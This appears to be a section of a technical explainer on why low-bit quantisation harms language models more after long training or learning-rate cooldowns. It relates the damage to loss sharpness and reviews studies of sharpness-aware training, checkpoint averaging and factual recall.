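A trained model's weights sit near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is called sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, and flat if they hardly change it. Quantisation rounds the weights, which changes them slightly, so it should do more harm when the minimum is sharp.

For a single weight at the bottom of a valley, the loss rises by approximately

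½ · h · e²

where e is the rounding error and h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the walls rise. Rounding a weight from 0.26 to 0.3 gives an error of 0.04. If h is 10, the loss rises by 0.008, and if h is 100, it rises by 0.08. With many weights, the valley has a curvature in each direction. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over a spacing s, the average rise is s²/24 times the sum of all the curvatures.

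This rule agrees well with the measurements. Going from 4 bits to 3 makes the spacing 7/3 times as wide, so the damage should grow by a factor of (7/3)², or about 5.4, the same factor as in the law of Kumar and colleagues. In the 160-million-parameter run, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues estimated the sum of the curvatures and found that it closely tracked the rounding damage, staying stable at a constant learning rate and rising abruptly during cooldown. The agreement may be partly luck, since GPTQ's errors are not independent and errors at 3 or 4 bits may be too large for the approximation.

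A high learning rate keeps a model out of sharp valleys because its steps are too long. In the simplest form of training, each update multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by (1 − ηh), where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If h is greater than 2/η, every update overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit, so lowering the rate during a cooldown lets the model settle in narrower valleys. The loss is lower there, but rounding the weights does more damage. Language models are trained with a more complicated method, and nobody has proved that the same limit applies to it.

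Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also measured how the loss changed around the weights of models trained with different peak learning rates. At lower rates, rounding moved the weights less but raised the loss more, because the loss rose much more steeply with distance from the trained weights.

### Raising the learning rate to make models more robust

Sharpness may also explain why longer-trained models can forget more of their general abilities during fine-tuning, a problem called catastrophic overtraining. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) added random noise to the weights of checkpoints from five models and measured how much the predictions changed. The sensitivity of SmolLM3 and Apertus stayed about the same during the long phase of training at a constant learning rate, then rose steeply once the rate fell. Fine-tuning also began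 to damage SmolLM3's other abilities much more at that point.

Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate drives overtraining, rather than the number of tokens alone. They did not test quantisation and acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Models can also become fragile at low rates for other reasons, as in the collapse of the ternary biography models.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, changed the training settings directly. They trained 60-million-parameter models on 12 billion to 192 billion tokens and found that 4-bit rounding did much more damage after the longest runs. This is consistent with the token-count explanation, but the learning rate also differed between runs. They had chosen the peak rate that gave the lowest loss before rounding, which fell from 0.001 for the shortest run to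 0.0003 for the longest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more tokens from that of a lower learning rate.

Watts and colleagues fixed the training length at 192 billion tokens and varied only the peak learning rate. Higher rates reduced the damage from rounding, up to 0.003, which was the highest rate they tried and ten times the best rate for the unrounded model. A cooldown over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest loss before rounding, but after rounding to 4 bits, a cooldown over the last 10 per cent gave a lower loss than one over the last 20 per cent.

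They also trained models with sharpness-aware minimisation. Each step of this method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights that keep the loss low when they change slightly. After 24 billion tokens, the method cut the damage done by 4-bit rounding from 0.14 to 0.08 nats, and after the longest runs it cut the damage by a factor of two to three. It roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but using it only during the cooldown adds about 10 per cent and keeps much of the benefit.

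Another option is to skip the cooldown and average the weights of several recent checkpoints. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did this with five checkpoints from their run with a constant learning rate. At full precision, the averaged model was worse than the models trained with a cooldown, but after 3-bit rounding it was at least as good as any of them.

### Token count or learning rate?

The two explanations make different predictions for models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens at different learning rates. The formula of Kumar and colleagues has no term for the learning rate, so quantisation should damage these models equally, but the damage differs. The predictions also differ for long training at a constant learning rate. If token count had a direct effect, the damage should keep increasing, but in SmolLM3 it stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, and in the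 160-million-parameter model it rose only slightly.

The learning rate is therefore the better explanation for most of the damage in these runs, but token count may also have some effect. The 70-million-parameter model became somewhat harder to quantise even with the constant-rate schedule. The 60-million-parameter models of Watts and colleagues also became more fragile in long runs with that schedule, even though those runs had lower peak learning rates. The longest reached 3,200 tokens per parameter, compared with about 625 in the 160-million-parameter experiment. Small models may become fragile as they approach their knowledge capacity, whatever the schedule. That would fit the severe losses at 4 bits in biography models trained on more facts than they could store, but nobody has tested it.

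Earlier parts of the learning-rate schedule must matter too, not only the final rate. In one comparison, rounding did less damage to a cosine run with a high peak rate than to runs that kept a lower rate constant until the cooldown. The cosine run also had a lower loss before rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found a smaller effect from weight decay, a setting that keeps weights from growing large.

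In practice, developers may still see the pattern that Kumar and colleagues described. If they choose the learning rate that minimises the loss before rounding, they will tend to lower it for longer runs, and the finished models will lose more when rounded. A developer who plans to release a 4-bit model can avoid part of this damage by choosing the schedule with the lowest loss after rounding, even if the 16-bit model is slightly worse.

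### What would this mean for stored facts?

None of these studies measures how many bits of factual knowledge a model stores before and after quantisation. The closest evidence comes from a test of sharpness-aware training on OLMo-2-1B. Watts and colleagues took a version trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, once with the standard method and once with the sharpness-aware one. They then quantised both models to 4 bits. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test factual knowledge, and GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems.

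| Test | Standard, before | Standard, 4-bit | Sharpness-aware, before | Sharpness-aware, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.1 | 50.2 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| Natural Questions | 20.9 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 18.2 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of ten tests | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |

Watts and colleagues report that the sharpness-aware model lost 40 per cent less of its average score. About 80 per cent of its advantage after rounding comes from GSM8K. On the two factual tests it lost less than the standard model, but it finished only 0.8 and 0.4 points ahead. A flatter minimum may therefore protect multi-step calculation much more than recall, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models. Both trained on the same number of tokens, so the comparison does not show how training length affects factual recall.

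Quantisation could damage recall of rare facts more than the average loss suggests, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu found for facts that other models had not learned. If a cooldown makes a model more sensitive to rounding, the model would plausibly lose its most weakly stored facts first. This is an inference, and the evidence on obscure facts is mixed, since Wu and colleagues found no such pattern on PopQA.

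A model trained for longer may lose a larger share of its facts to rounding and still end up with more of them. Suppose a short run teaches a model 100 rare facts and 4-bit rounding removes 10 per cent, leaving 90. If a longer run teaches it 150 and rounding removes 30 per cent, 105 remain. Longer training gives each fact more exposures, so the number of facts in the 4-bit model could keep rising after its average loss starts to worsen. The number could also start falling before the loss worsens, if rounding removes facts faster than the extra exposures add them. At 8 bits, the predicted damage is so small that rounding should remove few facts even after very long training.
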